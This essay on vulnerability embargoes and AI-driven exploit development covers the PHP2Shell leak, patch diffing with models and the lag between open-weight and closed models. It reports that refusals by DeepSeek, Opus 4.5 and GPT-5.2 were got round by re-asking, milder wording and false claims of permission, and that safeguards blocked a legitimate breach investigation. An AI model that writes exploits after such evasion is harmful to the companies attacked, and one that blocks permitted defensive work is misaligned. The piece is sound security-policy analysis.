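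PHP, the language behind some 70% of websites, is one of these. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) describes two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that had been in PHP for more than a decade. Researchers at OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Calif found and reported them, according to The Hacker News. Three reports of the same flaw arrived within six weeks. One of the flaws had come up in a 2024 security audit (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*), so some of the finders may have drawn on earlier knowledge of it.

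*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell came on 17 October, four days before the patches. Samba's duplicate reports came from people who wanted the bug fixed, but here, unless a researcher was running tests, someone hostile knew about the flaw during the embargo. It is unclear whether they found it themselves or learned of it through a leak. A shorter embargo helps in both cases, while telling fewer people helps only against leaks.

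### A public fix points to the flaw

Dirty Frag, the Linux flaw that another researcher worked out from its public fix, began with an earlier kernel flaw called Copy Fail. After Copy Fail was disclosed, Hyunwoo Kim realised that the fixes were insufficient and shared a further patch the same day. Kaufman explains that Kim followed the usual procedure, telling a closed list of security engineers what the flaw let attackers do while the bare fix went into the public code, so that only the fix's importance was secret.

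Copy Fail also shows a less obvious way attackers can learn from a fix. A patch shows where a mistake was, so anyone can check whether the developers missed part of it or made the same mistake nearby. Kim did this to help, but an attacker can do it too, and an attack on whatever the first fix missed would work even against people who had installed that fix.

Kaufman argues that reading every change is cheap with a model and has also become more rewarding, because so many changes are now security fixes. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 changes, ten fix a security flaw, and a model flags 90% of the security fixes and wrongly flags 5% of the other changes. An attacker gets about 59 changes to study, nine of them useful. If 50 of the 1,000 were security fixes, the attacker would get about 93, 45 of them useful. The same model's flags would then be right about half the time, up from about once in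 six or seven.

Kaufman also gave the full change that fixed the flaw to three models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all three identified it as a security fix. Given only the altered lines, without the accompanying notes, Google's model classified the change as definitely a security fix, OpenAI's as probably one, and Anthropic's as probably not one. Kaufman warns that each test was run only once and without a control group, so the results can't show how often the models would mistake other changes for security fixes. They do suggest that sparse notes, which Tarreau recommends, still slow a reader down a little.

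The next step, turning a fix into an attack, no longer requires a restricted model either. Epoch AI, a research group, had the open-weight model GLM 5.3 try to attack Firefox using only information that was public at the time of each release. The model developed attacks against six releases, according to Lbath and colleagues.

Merging fixes just before release, as BIND does, removes only the attackers' head start, because they can still compare the old and new versions afterwards. But a company that runs its software only on its own servers can install a fix without showing it to anyone.

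### People with advance notice

The PHP developers planned to release their patches on 21 October and the vulnerability details a day later. The details leaked on 20 October, the day before the patches were due, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) and The Hacker News.

Gooding (2026) reports in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* that the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, accused Chainguard, a company that supplies patched software to businesses, of breaking the embargo. Chainguard had shipped the fixes to its customers early, and its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploitation justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, thinks those reports don't hold up and that shipping early was the wrong decision.

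Barnes may be right about the reports Lorenc relied on, but the attempts recorded from 17 October make Lorenc's worry look reasonable. That doesn't justify one distributor acting alone, since an early fix exposes every other distributor's customers. A better rule would let any member report an attack to the group, and have everyone release the fix at once if the report is credible.

Embargoes on flaws in widely used software are hard to keep because so many parties need advance notice. If each has a 1% chance of leaking, a group of five leaks about 5% of the time and a group of 50 nearly 40%. Cutting the group leaves out distributors whose users then get the fix late. Microsoft made that trade-off when it gave some members of its sharing programme less notice and no attack code.

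A leak also does less harm if the person responsible knew little. People preparing for an emergency release often need only the date and the severity, so they don't all have to have the fix or an exploit.

### Capable models spread within months

Keeping a flaw secret protects less when many people have a model that can find it or write the exploit. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Four months later, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM 5.3, whose parameters anyone can download. Lbath and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared the two models on flaws in browser engines, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be due to chance.

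Z.ai saw the danger. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company trained GLM 5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, and held back the parameters for two weeks while it tested its safeguards and gave security partners early access. In the study mentioned earlier, silent updates took about twice that long to reach half of the vulnerable machines. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after release.

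Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the most detailed tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks. Taking over one of these networks requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the 32-step network, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a model released in February.

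| Who measured | What they compared | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, cited by Lbath and colleagues | GLM 5.3 and the US frontier | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Lbath and colleagues | Hacking ability of open and closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Scores on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |
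| Lbath and colleagues | First documented unaided discovery of real flaws, most of which proved genuine | About 10 months |

The longest lag is an upper bound, because a capability is counted only after someone has used a model on real software and published the result. The shorter lags come from tests in prepared environments. AISI's networks have no active defenders, and AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the jump Mythos Preview had made. The browser test suggests that an open model matched it within weeks of that warning, at least for that kind of exploit. Still, the estimates all put the delay at months, and probably less than a year.

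Open-weight models are also cheap and hard to police. AISI estimates that, on tasks both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could remove GLM-5.2's restrictions, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

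Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". His main example is a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. The attacker was careless enough to edit his own CV on a machine he used for attacks, and researchers recovered his files. He often typed only vague requests and let the model identify possible flaws and write the exploit code. The two models together flagged ten requests in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got round each refusal by using milder words and insisting that he had permission.

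This is strong evidence against relying on a model to judge its user's honesty, because a legitimate tester asks for the same things. It is weaker evidence against vetting, since nobody checked who he was before giving him the models. Identity checks might have stopped him, though Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of how such checks affect misuse. Attackers can also easily avoid the checks by using a model that anyone can download.

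Restrictions also hinder defenders. Axios reports that when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, safeguards prevented the leading American models from helping, so it used GLM-5.2 instead.

### What a few months can buy

AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with the best closed models to act before attackers have anything similar. Whether four months is enough depends on how quickly the software's owner can write a fix. If a partner used Mythos Preview to find a flaw on the first day, and the vendor took the Zero Day Initiative's median time of 96 to 119 days to fix it, users would have less than four weeks to install the fix before GLM 5.3 came out. According to Lbath and colleagues, Chrome's developers took 16 to 26 days to fix flaws whose reports named an AI system as the finder, which would give users more than three months.

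Even that head start is too short for some users. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which a patch for company desktop software could take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. Testing causes much of the delay in large organisations, and Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* raises the possibility that AI could do this testing in a copy of the company's systems. If that sped up patching, the same head start would protect far more people.

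Some evidence suggests that software makers are using their time. CVE records that vendors and projects issue for their own products rose 2.8 times in 2026, compared with 1.6 times for those from outside researchers and similar issuers. Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have gained most from AI vulnerability discovery so far. But many of them could have used public models to find these vulnerabilities, so the figures don't show how much restricting Mythos Preview contributed.

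PHP's developers had far longer and used the time badly. The 2024 audit had found one of the PHP2Shell flaws, but nobody knew how to use it to run code, and the possible fixes risked breaking older programs and add-ons. According to Greig, the security team decided by consensus and feared making the wrong choice, so work on a fix stopped and restarted for months. The flaw drew serious attention only in August 2026, after a review by AI companies. In those two years, the lack of a known exploit protected users but also removed the pressure to fix the flaw. Calif then used AI to help build the missing exploits.

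The damage was nonetheless smaller than many people feared. Whittaker reports that a wave of mass website hacks was largely averted. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) describes an attack by China-linked hackers that compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network connected to the US government. The attack was serious for its victims, but its scale was tiny compared with the number of sites that run PHP. The embargo probably helped limit the damage, since a fix was ready the day after the leak. Publicity probably helped too, because companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) reports that the proofs of concept circulating that evening varied in how well they worked, which may have held back attackers who depended on them.

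Most attackers also choose whatever is easiest. The man in Addis Ababa wanted companies he could break into, and nothing in Uren's account suggests that he cared which flaw let him in. If an exploit is hard to get, an attacker like him will usually try another flaw. Withholding the exploit therefore protects users of the first product, but it may only move the harm to somebody else. It reduces total harm when the next-easiest attack takes more effort or fails more often, but that reduction is less likely when an agent can try hundreds of targets with little effort.

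Withholding an exploit still somewhat hinders attackers who have a good model. GLM 5.3 and Mythos Preview both failed in more than five out of six attempts on the browser flaws. Repeated attempts will eventually succeed on some flaws and never on others, and an attacker without a tested exploit has to find out which flaws are which.

Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. The fixed versions that Recorded Future lists are all in the 8.2 to 8.5 series, so anyone running an older series generally has to upgrade or find a supplier who has adapted the fix. These owners benefit from every month without an easy exploit, long after everyone else has patched. But they may stay exposed for years while models keep getting cheaper and better. Before they upgrade, a free model may be able to build an exploit that only a restricted model could build when the patch came out. A delay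 therefore helps them mainly if somebody uses it to isolate or replace the old machines.

### What can stay secret, and for how long

Attack taxonomies are the hardest to withhold, because anyone with a model can make a new one. Calif did this to look for flaws in the part of PHP that rebuilds stored data. According to its *MAD Bugs*, researchers had Claude turn about 20 old public advisories into a list of types of flaw, then search a current version of PHP for more. Claude found one that had been there for 21 years. Calif didn't report a search without the list, so we don't know how much the list helped. But closing a published taxonomy would not have prevented this work unless the advisories were withdrawn too, and those have been widely copied.

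The existence of a flaw in popular open-source code is almost as hard to hide for long. Many people search the same code with similar tools, and the fix will be public even if the report is not. Such a flaw may stay secret for weeks, as happened with PHP in 2026, or for only hours, as with Dirty Frag. A flaw in a small project that few people examine could stay secret much longer.

Withholding a working exploit for a flaw that already has a patch can delay attackers, though not always by much. If the flaw is easy to exploit, the best models can recreate the exploit within hours. They may fail on a harder flaw, and most attackers either don't have those models or haven't used them this way. In those cases, withholding the exploit protects users for weeks or months, which is worthwhile if they are installing the patch. Once the exploit leaks, that protection is permanently lost, as it is for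 a packaged tool that attackers can copy.

Secrecy is most likely to work when a flaw took a lot of work to find, only a few people know about it, and the public never sees the software's code or fixes. An outsider then has no patch to study and few people to get the secret from, and must repeat most of the search. The company still can't be sure that nobody has done so, so it needs to fix the flaw while it remains secret.
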